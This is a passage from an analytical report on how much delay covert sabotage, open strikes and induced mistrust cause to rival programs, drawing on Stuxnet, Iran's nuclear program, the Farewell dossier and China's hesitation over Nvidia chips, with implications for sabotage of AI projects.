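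More speed, intensity or control usually means less of the other two. An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target, so it makes more mistakes and the victim is more likely to notice. Attacking more machines, or doing more harm to each, increases the chance that somebody finds the intrusion and shuts it down. Careful preparation improves control but takes time. Maschmeyer argues that an attacker can do well on at most two of the three, and that operations are usually too slow, too weak or too unreliable to achieve much.

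Stuxnet took five years to develop, according to Maschmeyer. It may have delayed Iran's first 1,900 kilograms of uranium by two to five months, so each month of delay took at least a year of development. Langner and some American officials estimated a delay of two years, which is still less than half the development time. Some of the development probably overlapped with the attack, if the early version was already active in 2007. Preparation time matters less to a state that starts before it needs the result, but it matters a great deal when the target is changing quickly, because what the attacker learned at the beginning may be out of date by the end.

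Maschmeyer tested the theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine. In three, the disruption was very short compared with the time the operation took.

| Operation | Length of the whole operation | Disruption ended within |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | 75 minutes |

The second attack on the power grid took a year longer than the first, but the Ukrainians recovered from it sooner. Maschmeyer explains that the attackers attempted something more severe and achieved only part of it. He rates the strategic value of all three as negligible. He considers Ukraine a hard test for his theory, since Russia is a leading cyber power and knew Ukrainian systems and institutions well. Still, five operations against one country are not many, and a power cut is a different goal from slowly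 wearing out machines. Stuxnet's effects lasted months because nobody at Natanz knew there was anything to repair.

### Replies to the trilemma

Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, accepts that cyber operations involve trade-offs between speed, scale and control, but doubts that secrecy causes them, since bomber commanders in the Second World War faced the same trade-offs. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, answers that a bomb is just as destructive when the victim knows it is coming, while a hacker who is discovered can lose everything. The attacks on Vemork and Natanz partly support his argument. Extra guards at Vemork discouraged a second commando raid but could not stop the bombers, while Iran could protect itself against Stuxnet by finding and deleting it.

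Healey would add secrecy as a fourth quantity that attackers can trade away. Maschmeyer holds that every such operation needs a minimum level of secrecy until it has taken effect. Langner's account of Stuxnet supports Healey's view, because the same attackers seem to have accepted a greater risk of discovery with the later version than with the earlier one.

A more serious objection is that some attacks reach thousands of targets at once. Healey cites SolarWinds, in which Russian hackers gained potential access to 18,000 organizations through widely used software. Maschmeyer replies that SolarWinds was espionage, which does not have to break anything, and that sabotage on that scale is hard to direct toward a particular goal. A state that wants to slow one rival project has little use for a weapon that might also hit its own companies and allies. Stuxnet was meant for one plant but infected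 computers in other countries.

Healey's best point is that researchers judge attacks one at a time and so miss their combined effect. Besides Stuxnet, Iran faced export controls, faulty parts from abroad and the killing of its nuclear scientists. Albright and Stricker describe these pressures together, and according to the Hertie School, Lindsay has since come to see the worm as one part of a two-decade campaign. A loss of two months might matter much more if it was one of many and used up parts that Iran couldn't replace. But every operation that comes to light gives the target a reason to look for the next one. The inspectors' figures don't separate the effects of these measures, so they don't show whether the campaign as a whole achieved more than Stuxnet did.

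Some of the slowness may also be a choice. An article in War on the Rocks blames US Cyber Command's long preparation times on habits inherited from the National Security Agency, which valued patience over speed. The trade-off remains, but this suggests that a different organization could give up some control to act sooner.

AI could ease the trade-off among speed, intensity and control. In 2022 Maschmeyer expected new technology to shift the balance without removing the need to choose, while Healey thought it would probably help attackers more than defenders. AI systems have become far better at hacking since then, and Just Security expects AI agents to do the work of whole organizations, which would make long campaigns easier to sustain. An operation like Stuxnet might take much less than five years to prepare. But its makers would still have to keep the damage low enough to pass for ordinary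 breakdowns, and at Natanz that limited the delay at least as much as the slow preparation did.

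## Later sabotage and open air strikes against Iran's nuclear program

After Stuxnet, attackers stopped trying to make the damage to Iran's nuclear program look like ordinary breakdowns. Assassins killed scientists between 2010 and 2020. An explosion destroyed a centrifuge assembly building in July 2020, and another blacked out the Natanz plant in April 2021. Israel and the United States then bombed the program openly in June 2025 and attacked Iran again starting in February 2026. Sabotage and open strikes hit the same program within a few years, so Iran is a good case for comparing how much delay each causes.

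### Killings, an explosion and a blackout

Between 2010 and 2012, assassins killed four scientists connected with the program. In November 2020, they killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier weapons research. According to The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power*, Israel was reportedly behind some of the killings.

There is no reliable estimate of the delay they caused. Inspectors could count broken centrifuges but couldn't measure the unwritten knowledge lost when a scientist died. David Albright, a former inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, told Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters in 2026 that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". He thinks the loss of experts makes it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. That loss might delay Iran by years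 if a first design failed, or not at all if the surviving colleagues knew enough.

The killings did not stop enrichment, and Iran responded to the last one by enriching more. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20% uranium-235 and less cooperation with inspectors. The bill was already some months old, so the killing sped up its passage but did not prompt it. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, points out that Iran has kept the Additional Protocol suspended since 2021. This agreement gives inspectors wider access, including to centrifuge factories.

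An explosion on 2 July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of the assembly building at Natanz, where Iran developed its more advanced centrifuges. The building had taken five to six years to build and had been open for two at most. A Middle Eastern intelligence official blamed Israel. K. Campbell, a former US military intelligence officer, estimated in ClearanceJobs that the loss delayed the nuclear program by between zero days and two or three months. The upper figure allows for investigations, new security measures and the time experts would spend designing a replacement. Iran still had over 500 advanced centrifuges elsewhere at Natanz and more than 6,000 older IR-1 centrifuges, which could keep enriching uranium while engineers replaced the building.

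Campbell was asking how soon Iran could make a bomb with the centrifuges it already had. Iran's plan to mass-produce better centrifuges was probably delayed by more than three months, since the only comparable building had taken at least five years to build.

Iran promised a bigger replacement for the sabotaged above-ground building and chose to put it underground, at a site near Natanz that outsiders call Pickaxe Mountain. The Center for Strategic and International Studies still lists the planned centrifuge assembly plant among the possible explanations for the construction. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that the halls are at least 100 meters down. The heaviest American bunker-busting bomb reportedly penetrates about 60 meters (Croucher 2026, *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*). The sabotage therefore led Iran to dig a site that is very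 hard to bomb.

In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and the sudden stop damaged an unknown number of its roughly 6,000 IR-1 centrifuges. News reports put the setback at nine months. Olli Heinonen, a former senior IAEA official, told The Intercept that replacing the electrical equipment would take only weeks, while cleaning metal dust out of the pipes would take much longer. He thought Iran could save time by abandoning the damaged cascades and installing newer IR-2m centrifuges in an empty part of the hall, which would take about six months. An IR-2m does four times the work of an IR-1, so 1,500 of them would match Natanz's full capacity before the blackout, and Iran had already installed 1,000.

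These two explosions were covert but not clandestine, since Iran knew about the damage within hours. American and Israeli sources soon told reporters that Israel had caused the blackout, so the attackers lost most of their deniability.

### How the blackout led to 60% uranium

Two days after the blackout, an Iranian official announced that Iran would begin enriching uranium to 60% in response. This was a large step toward a weapon, because most of the work of enrichment comes early. If a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235, and keeps all seven, it has to remove about 988 of the other atoms to reach 60%. It then has to remove only about four more to reach 90%, the level usual for weapons.

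By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this uranium, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. The sabotage set back Iran's enrichment capacity by perhaps six to nine months, but Iran also cited the sabotage as its reason for making this uranium, which now worries its opponents most.

The blackout may not have been the real reason Iran began enriching to 60%. Iran was negotiating in Vienna over a return to the 2015 nuclear agreement and wanted leverage, and it had been enriching beyond the agreement's limits since the United States withdrew. It might have gone to 60% later without the blackout. But if the blackout brought that decision forward by even a year, it probably shortened Iran's path to a bomb on balance.

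### The June 2025 strikes

Israel bombed Iranian nuclear and military sites for 12 days. Seven American B-2 bombers joined the campaign, dropping fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan, where Iran kept much of its enriched uranium. The attacks also killed leading nuclear scientists, including Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, who had survived an assassination attempt in 2010 and gone on to run Iran's atomic energy organization.

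Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, about 22 times as many as Stuxnet may have broken. Within days, American officials publicly disagreed about how long the strikes had delayed the program. MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) describes a leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, which put the setback at "a few months". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the delay was years, and President Trump said it was decades. A week later, the Pentagon's spokesman estimated one to two years. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said "many years".

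The officials who had ordered the strikes had an obvious reason to prefer large numbers, and the DIA's analysts had only a few days' evidence. In CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*, Mark Cancian and Chris Park give another reason the estimates differ. The time Iran needs to rebuild its program is different from the time it needs to make one weapon, and commentators kept treating an estimate of one as if it settled the other.

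Rebuilding takes much longer. In May 2025 Iran was running over a hundred cascades of 160 to 180 centrifuges each, and it would also need to restore laboratories, weapons workshops and test sites. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could have "a few cascades" spinning again within months. That is a small fraction of the old program, but it could be enough to make one bomb from a large existing stock of uranium enriched to 60%. James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, two arms control experts, estimated that Iran could build a weapon within a year by combining its surviving centrifuges, some new ones, an undeclared site and the uranium it had already enriched.

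American intelligence agencies came to a similar view. Slattery and colleagues report that before the strikes, the agencies thought Iran could produce the material and build a bomb in about three to six months, and that afterwards they thought it would take nine months to a year. This implies a delay of between three months (from six to nine) and nine months (from three to 12), with a midpoint of about six.

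The leaked DIA report now looks like less of an outlier than it did. CSIS describes it as suggesting that Iran could have a weapon in nine months, the bottom of the range the agencies later settled on. "A few months" was a reasonable estimate for one bomb, and the Pentagon's one to two years may be a reasonable estimate for the program, but "decades" is hard to defend for either.

### What the 2026 war added

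The second round of open attacks seems to have added almost no delay on the shorter timeline. American intelligence estimates of how long Iran would need for a bomb were the same in May 2026, after two months of war, as they had been the previous summer. Most American strikes had targeted conventional forces, leaders and arms factories, though Israel hit several nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing plant in late March. Some analysts told Slattery and colleagues that there were also few major nuclear targets left that could be destroyed easily and safely. Eric Brewer, who once led American assessments of Iran's program, said the remaining uranium was probably too deep for American bombs to reach.

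Albright's institute takes a more favorable view of the war. *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*, by Vilches Arguello, summarizes the institute's May 2026 finding that the strikes badly damaged the facilities and killed many of the people Iran would need to turn enriched uranium into a working weapon. In June, when a reporter asked Albright whether Iran had come out of the war stronger, he said one would have to be "delirious" to think so (Iran International, *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war*, 2026).

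Before 2025, Iran's slowest step might have been either enrichment or building the weapon itself. If the institute is right, building a reliable weapon could now take longest, because Iran already has uranium enriched to 60%, and further damage to that work would add delay that a count of centrifuges would not show. However, the intelligence estimates cover both steps, and they did not change. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) quotes Ellie Geranmayeh, an Iran specialist at the European Council on Foreign Relations, as saying that "the capability is largely still there".

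### What survived and who can check it

The bombing did not remove the uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that 265 to 287 kilograms may be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. Most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. Sources told The Jerusalem Post that digging it out secretly could take months or even years, but that a tenth of it might be enough for a bomb. *Satellite images Show Iran Repairing and Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions* (Delrue, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Iran had buried the three tunnel entrances at Isfahan, which made its own access harder. American agencies reportedly believe that Iranian workers can still get in through a narrow opening.

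Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges are left. FDD says a few hundred advanced centrifuges may have survived, while Croucher reports that Israel and the United States believe Iran moved thousands to Pickaxe Mountain after the 2025 bombing. The difference would matter a great deal for a full program but might not for one bomb, since even a few hundred machines would fill two or three cascades, about what Grossi expected Iran to restore within months.

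Iran has been rebuilding some of the destroyed sites. In the autumn of 2024, Israel destroyed Taleghan 2, a building that was part of Iran's suspected weapons work. About a year later it was nearly complete again, with a large chamber that could be used for explosives tests, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. The enrichment plants hit in June 2025 showed no such clean-up at the time. *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, September 2025) found no acceleration at Pickaxe Mountain and no sign that Iran could rebuild quickly. A year later, *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more building there than at any earlier point in the site's history. Satellite images of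 trucks on a road don't show what is inside the mountain, but Iran had clearly not given up on the site.

The loss of inspections makes all these estimates less certain. Inspectors should normally check uranium this close to weapons grade every month. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026, 17 months after the first strikes, inspectors had still not seen the stockpile or any of the bombed sites. Iran refuses to discuss their return while the United States threatens further attacks. The UN nuclear agency does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the strikes began.

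In September 2025, for the first time in over 15 years, Albright's Institute for Science and International Security (2025) gave no estimate of how fast Iran could produce weapon-grade uranium. It could identify no route to such uranium through Iran's known centrifuge plants, and any figure would have rested on "unsubstantiated speculation" about centrifuges that inspectors had never counted. The strikes probably lengthened the time Iran needs. But they also removed the best way to tell when that time has run out, so a cautious opponent may have to act as if the delay were shorter than it is.

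### Whether attacks slow programs or spur them

An attack can make a weapon harder to build while making a government more determined to build it. Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is the usual example of both. CSIS notes that Iraq tried to continue in secret and found it extremely difficult. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) agrees that the bombing forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but argues that it also set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before. By this account, Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb a decade later.

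Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* (2011) compared attacks on nuclear facilities in several countries and found that some had delayed the target's program. Syria never restarted its project after Israel bombed its reactor in 2007, but North Korea had helped develop that reactor, and Syria had little of its own to rebuild from. Iran makes its own centrifuges and has run them for nearly two decades, so its case is closer to Iraq's than to Syria's, though its program is technically far ahead of both.

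There are signs that the attacks have hardened opinion in Tehran. In October 2025, four months after the first strikes, Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the Supreme Leader, said on television that if he could return to the 1990s, when he was defense minister, he would support developing a bomb. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, opens with his remark. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that Iran's case for a weapon may be growing stronger as the war continues. Shamkhani's remark doesn't show that Iran has decided to build a bomb, and American agencies and the IAEA still say that it halted its warhead effort in 2003. But CSIS's *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program* treats rebuilding as ultimately a political choice. If that is right, a change of mind in Tehran could matter more than the destruction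 of another thousand centrifuges.

### Time bought per attack

Open air strikes clearly delayed Iran's nuclear program as a whole more than covert sabotage did. The June 2025 strikes stopped enrichment at all of Iran's known plants, and no covert operation came near to doing that. The advantage is much smaller for the delay to a single bomb, which was about three to nine months after the strikes. Stuxnet caused a delay of two to five months, measured by uranium output, and the 2021 blackout caused one of six to nine months, measured by lost capacity. These measures differ, but none suggests that bombing was many times more effective.

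Comparing delay per attack also makes the bombing look more effective than it was, because the June 2025 campaign lasted 12 days and drew on more than 15 years of American study of Fordow, whereas the blackout was a single operation. The 2026 war was far larger than either and did not measurably increase the time Iran needs for a bomb. The June 2025 campaign had large, known plants to hit, but most of what remained afterward was buried. Croucher reports that analysts at CSIS consider bombing Iran every few months unsustainable.

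Covert sabotage was cheaper and less dangerous, but its record looks worse once Iran's responses are included. After the two explosions, Iran dug a site under a mountain and stockpiled uranium enriched to 60%. It might have done both anyway, but they are the main reasons the later bombing caused so little delay on the shorter timeline.

| Attack | Method | Low estimate of delay | High estimate of delay | Iran's response |
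|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists, 2010–2020 | Covert killings | no reliable figure | no reliable figure | 20% enrichment and fewer inspections after the 2020 killing |
| Assembly building, July 2020 | Explosion, probably covert sabotage | none (time to a bomb) | 2–3 months (time to a bomb) | a larger replacement, planned inside Pickaxe Mountain |
| Natanz blackout, April 2021 | Covert explosion | about 6 months (enrichment capacity) | 9 months (enrichment program) | 60% enrichment and more efficient centrifuges |
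| Nuclear sites, June 2025 | Open air and missile strikes | "a few months" (DIA) | "many years" (Israel) or "decades" (Trump) | no inspectors at bombed sites, Isfahan tunnels buried |
| War from February 2026 | Open strikes, mostly on non-nuclear targets | none beyond 2025 (time to a bomb) | major damage to weapons work, no figure in months | more building at Pickaxe Mountain, still no inspectors at bombed sites |

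## Delay caused by suspicion, mistrust and added security

Sabotage can delay a program through managers' reactions as well as through broken machines. A manager who can't tell why equipment keeps failing may switch off working machines to inspect them, dismiss good engineers, repeat finished work, turn away suppliers or forbid teams to talk to one another. All of this takes time and requires nothing more from the attacker. A scholar interviewed by American University (2023) had written that cyber sabotage operations such as Stuxnet "weaponize friction, reduce efficiency, and cause frustration to accumulate".

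But suspicion can also help the target. Leaders who know their program is under attack can protect it and stop blaming their staff for failures an enemy caused.

### Making Iranian engineers doubt themselves

The makers of Stuxnet wanted to break Iran's centrifuges and also to make Iran lose faith in its own engineers. Officials who had taken part expected the Iranians to blame the failures on bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence, according to interviews for *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012). One participant said the failures were meant to "make them feel they were stupid, which is what happened".

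According to these officials, Iran did much more than make repairs. When a few centrifuges failed, managers shut down whole groups of 164 to check every machine for sabotage, and they also dismissed people. Staff at the International Atomic Energy Agency heard that the Iranians no longer trusted their instruments and had sent people to sit in the plant and radio back what they saw. The agency's cameras showed that workers had removed centrifuges that had seemed to be running well.

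The shutdowns could reduce output far more than the failures did, because Natanz could normally replace a broken centrifuge without stopping the others. If four machines in a group of 164 fail and take a week to replace, the plant loses four machine-weeks of work. Stopping the whole group for that week would raise the loss to 164 machine-weeks, 41 times as much.

The estimate that Stuxnet may have delayed Iran by two to five months already includes these losses, so adding them would count them twice. It is based on how much uranium Natanz produced, and production falls whether machines break or managers switch them off. The output figures could miss only slower effects, such as the loss of work that dismissed engineers would have done later. Sanger thinks those effects may have been large. GBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012) quotes him as saying that we will never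 know whether Iran would otherwise have built far better centrifuges.

Sanger's sources were anonymous, and many of them had a stake in calling the operation clever. Their story is also not fully consistent, because if the Iranians were searching every machine for sabotage, they can't have blamed only themselves. The CIA had been slipping faulty parts and designs into Iran's program for years, with little effect, so the Iranians may already have had reason to suspect an enemy.

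### A model of hidden distortion

*Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) uses a mathematical model to examine whether self-doubt could make a government abandon a project altogether. In the model, a sender wants to stop a project that a target is pursuing. The target doesn't know the project's true chance of success and has to judge it from a signal, such as test results. If nobody interferes, the signal equals the true chance. A hidden attack divides the signal by 1 + γ, where γ (gamma) measures the strength of the attack. When γ is 1, a project with a 60% chance of success looks like one with a 30% chance. The attack changes only what the target believes and doesn't damage the project itself.

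The sender is either skilled or unskilled, and attacking is easier for a skilled sender. The target doesn't know which type it faces, but initially believes the sender is unskilled with probability *p*. The sender decides whether to threaten sanctions, in public, and whether to attack, in secret. The target then sees any threat and the signal, and either gives up or carries on.

A target that continues its project loses *S* to sanctions and gains *V* if the project succeeds. If the true chance of success is *b*, its expected gain from continuing is *bV* − *S*. Giving up gains it nothing but avoids the sanctions, so a fully informed target would give up whenever *b* is below *S*/*V*.

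Vićić and colleagues focus on the case in which both kinds of sender threaten sanctions but only the skilled one attacks. This requires the benefit of an attack to be greater than its cost to a skilled sender but smaller than its cost to an unskilled one. The target must be uncertain whether it has been attacked, because if every sender attacked, or none did, it would know how to read its results and could correct for any distortion.

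A target in doubt takes an average. Its signal may be accurate, with probability *p*, or may need multiplying by 1 + γ, with probability 1 − *p*. This makes it somewhat more hopeful than its results alone would justify, but if an attack really is under way, it isn't hopeful enough. An attacked target gives up whenever its true chance is below

(*S*/*V*) ÷ [*p*/(1 + γ) + (1 − *p*)].

The part in square brackets is less than one, so this threshold is higher than *S*/*V*. The target therefore abandons some projects it would have continued if it had known the truth.

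Suppose success is worth 100, sanctions cost 30 and γ is 1. If such attacks were impossible, the target would give up when its chance of success was below 30%. The table shows what happens when they are possible.

| Target's initial belief that the sender is skilled | Gives up below this true chance if attacked | Gives up below this true chance if not attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% | 29% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% |
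| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 80% | 33% | 17% |
| almost 100% | 30% | 15% |

A hidden attack works best on a target that hardly expects one. As the target grows more suspicious, the attack becomes less effective, until it achieves no more than sanctions alone would. But the sender can't simply stop, because a target that is almost sure it is being attacked assumes that its true prospects are twice as good as they look. If the attacks ended, it would continue any project with more than a 15% chance of success. The sender has to keep attacking just to raise that threshold back to 30%, where sanctions alone would have set it. Vićić and colleagues conclude that the sender can end up worse off than if it had never been able to attack covertly. An unskilled sender is always worse off, because the target discounts bad results that nobody has tampered with.

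The effects in the table depend on sanctions or some similar cost that the target can avoid by giving up. If continuing were free, doubt would never make the target give up, because even a 1% chance of success would be worth having. An AI project's spending on chips and electricity might serve as such a cost. However, a state that quits an AI race lets its rival win, and fear of that would push it to continue.

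The model probably overstates how effective hidden attacks are. Its target concludes that nobody is attacking when it sees a signal too good to have been distorted, but a bad signal doesn't make it more suspicious than it was at the start. A more careful target would become more suspicious after poor results, because they are more common under attack. If every true chance is equally likely beforehand, correcting for this lowers the 50% in the table to 45% and the 40% to 36%, which shrinks the effect by between a quarter and two-fifths.

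The model also doesn't include time, so we can use it to work out whether a target quits, but not how many months a doubtful target loses by hesitating or changing course.

This is a problem for MAIM, which relies on states warning one another that they may use covert sabotage. A rival that takes the warning seriously will blame its disappointing results on sabotage and keep going, rather than doubt its own approach. An announced threat can still deter a rival by making it expect costly damage. Vićić and colleagues recognize this conflict between revealing an ability to deter others and hiding it to keep it useful.

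### How well the model fits Iran and North Korea

Vićić and colleagues suggest that Stuxnet helped bring Iran to the negotiating table. They argue that Iran had shown little interest in limiting its program before 2007 and became more receptive while its centrifuges were mysteriously failing. Secret talks followed, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits in return for sanctions relief.

The timing only partly fits. Researchers found Stuxnet in 2010, five years before the agreement, so according to the model, its effect on Iran's confidence should have faded long before Iran signed. Vićić and colleagues reply that the talks had gained their own momentum by then. That is possible, but sanctions also became much harsher in those years, and harsher sanctions make a target more likely to give up whether or not anyone has distorted its results. Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium also grew about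 tenfold between 2008 and 2013, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its government doubted its engineers could deliver.

Iran became quicker to suspect sabotage after the discovery of Stuxnet. When it accused Israel over the 2020 fire at Natanz, Israeli Defense Minister Benny Gantz answered that not everything that happens in Iran is necessarily related to Israel. After the 2021 blackout, Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif told lawmakers that "this cowardly act will strengthen our position in the talks", because Iran could now fill the plant with better centrifuges. Vićić and colleagues contrast his defiance with the self-blame of the Stuxnet years. But the blackout was caused by an explosion, which Iran would not have mistaken for bad engineering even if it had never heard of Stuxnet. The attack therefore could not have caused the kind of doubt the model describes, and Iran's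 reaction is weak evidence that attacks meant to cause such doubt lose their effect once a target expects them.

North Korea's missile program is a closer match, if the United States sabotaged it at all. Only one of eight early tests of one missile succeeded, and Kim Jong-un reportedly ordered an investigation into American interference. Instead of punishing his engineers, he built them luxury apartments, held rallies in their honor and gave one of them a piggyback ride, according to Vićić and colleagues. North Korea now appears to be mass-producing intermediate-range missiles. Officials and experts disagree strongly about whether the United States ever seriously tried to sabotage the tests, and new missiles often fail without sabotage. If there was none, the suspicion of it gave the engineers an excuse for the failures.

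### Flawed technology for the Soviet Union

The American Farewell operation was designed to succeed even if the target discovered it. In 1981 France told the United States that it had a source inside the KGB, Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, code-named Farewell. He had supplied about 4,000 documents on the KGB's theft of Western technology. The documents showed what Soviet agents still wanted and what they had already obtained, which was between two-thirds and three-quarters of what they had been asked for.

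Gus Weiss, who worked on President Reagan's National Security Council staff, proposed giving the Soviets the items on the list, altered to look genuine on arrival and fail later. In *The Farewell Dossier*, a 1996 article for the CIA's journal, Weiss recalls telling the agency's director that the United States could not lose. Even if the KGB learned of the plan, the Soviets would probably "question and reject everything" their agents had collected, including the many items that worked.

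Weiss reports that altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, that flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline, and that defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. He gives no figures for lost output or time, and he is describing the results of his own idea. He also writes that the Soviets never detected the program. If so, the most interesting part of his plan, making the Soviets reject what they bought, was never tested, because they had no reason to reject it without knowing about the sabotage.

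The best-known story about Farewell is that of a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. Weiss doesn't mention this story, which comes from a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, another member of Reagan's National Security Council staff. In Reed's account, the KGB stole pipeline software from a Canadian company after American intelligence had altered it, and the software later raised the pressure far beyond what the pipe could bear. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, retold the story on its blog, Unredacted. *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) acknowledges that the group had found no government documents about the explosion and relied largely on Reed's recollections.

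Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the region in 1982, called the story rubbish. He told The Moscow Times, in *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, that the only explosion he knew of that year happened in April and had nothing to do with software. He said builders had failed to weigh the pipe down in marshy ground or give it a bend to absorb changes in temperature, so it rose to the surface, expanded on a warm day and snapped in the cold of the night. Chelyabinsk went without gas for the day it took workers to rebuild the damaged sections. Accounts of the alleged sabotage also disagree on its date. Reed's book reportedly puts the explosion in the summer, and the blog puts it around Halloween.

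Pchelintsev, a KGB veteran, has reason to deny that the CIA fooled his service, but his account is detailed and no document supports Reed's. The explosion is therefore best left out of any estimate of what sabotage can do. Even if Reed is right, it would be an example of damage, not of delay through mistrust.

Another KGB veteran, Mikhail Leontyev, told the same newspaper that the service checked its secret purchases thoroughly. If he was right, the Soviets were already spending effort on inspections before any sabotage, and Weiss's claim that they never noticed is harder to believe.

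The Soviet program for stealing technology suffered its clearest loss from an open measure, the expulsion or exposure of about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. This happened because the CIA shared Vetrov's information with NATO governments. Weiss writes that the KGB's technology collection in Europe collapsed as a result.

### China's suspicion of Nvidia's chips

Weiss hoped that a rival would reject useful technology for fear that it contained a trap, and China came closer to doing so in 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker AI chip, to comply with American limits on exports to China. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that the Trump administration halted its sale in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, but China hesitated. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) reports that China's internet regulator had labeled some American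 chips a security risk and was asking about backdoors, hidden functions that would let the US government into the machines. Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

The hesitation also affected sales of a better chip, Nvidia's H200, which had been the most powerful AI chip on the market until late 2024. President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell it to China in December 2025, but by May 2026 the company had earned no revenue from H200 sales there. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), Beijing cited cybersecurity but also feared that large imports of American chips would hold back China's own chip industry.

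In July Beijing prepared to let a few companies buy Nvidia H200 chips, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, puts this at less than half of what Chinese companies had asked for. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by mid-August, although Washington had cleared such companies to buy up to 100,000 each. The Hong Kong financial news site now財經 adds, in *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, that Beijing's restrictions kept Nvidia from selling about 500,000 H200s it was holding, mainly for Chinese customers.

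An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 500,000 H200s would equal nearly 30% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. No saboteur has ever put that many AI chips out of use. China went at least seven months without most of them while its AI developers were short of chips. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who said Beijing probably relented to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck", which suggests that some of the delay was in the step that limited overall progress.

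Suspicion was probably the smaller part of this. Beijing wanted companies to keep the chips outside mainland China and let them use the chips in Hong Kong. That protects Chinese chipmakers from competition, but it wouldn't protect an AI model from a chip with a hidden flaw, since the company would be training on the same hardware in a different place. Officials also asked buyers why they couldn't use a Chinese chip, which is a question about industrial policy. The restrictions then eased when demand for computing power rose, although nothing had made the chips safer.

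Chinese buyers don't seem to have been very frightened either. *NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University* (Leong, 2026) describes procurement records showing that a university with close ties to military research acquired H200s. Such a buyer had more reason than most in China to worry about an American backdoor.

The dispute still shows that fear of sabotage can keep equipment out of a program without any actual sabotage. This is most likely when the fear supports something the government already wanted, so an attacker could not count on it. The loss is also at most half a million chips, because Chinese companies can use computing power abroad.

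### The cost of security at AI companies

AI companies have also become more secretive. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted access to its new algorithms, and that employees had to check that a colleague belonged to a project before discussing it in shared offices. The company sped up these measures after accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of copying its models. The main worry was theft, but a fear of sabotage would lead to the same rules, which would slow people down in the same way.

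Companies don't publish how much time they lose to such rules. *Los Alamos from Below*, a talk by the physicist Richard Feynman, describes young technicians who ran calculations for the American atomic bomb without knowing what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months. He credited their new enthusiasm and the better methods they invented once they understood the work. This is one man's anecdote about a small group, and few AI researchers know as little about their work as those technicians did. But it suggests that secrecy causes more delay than the time people spend asking for permission, because they can't improve work they don't understand.

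Even a small slowdown matters if it lasts. In the example at the start of this report, three months of hidden sabotage made a project 0.9 months late and left it with 99 units of work to do at 10 a month. If the owner responds to the discovery with security rules that slow all later work by 8%, the remaining work takes almost 10.8 months instead of 9.9. The rules add about as much delay as the sabotage did, bringing the total to nearly 1.8 months.

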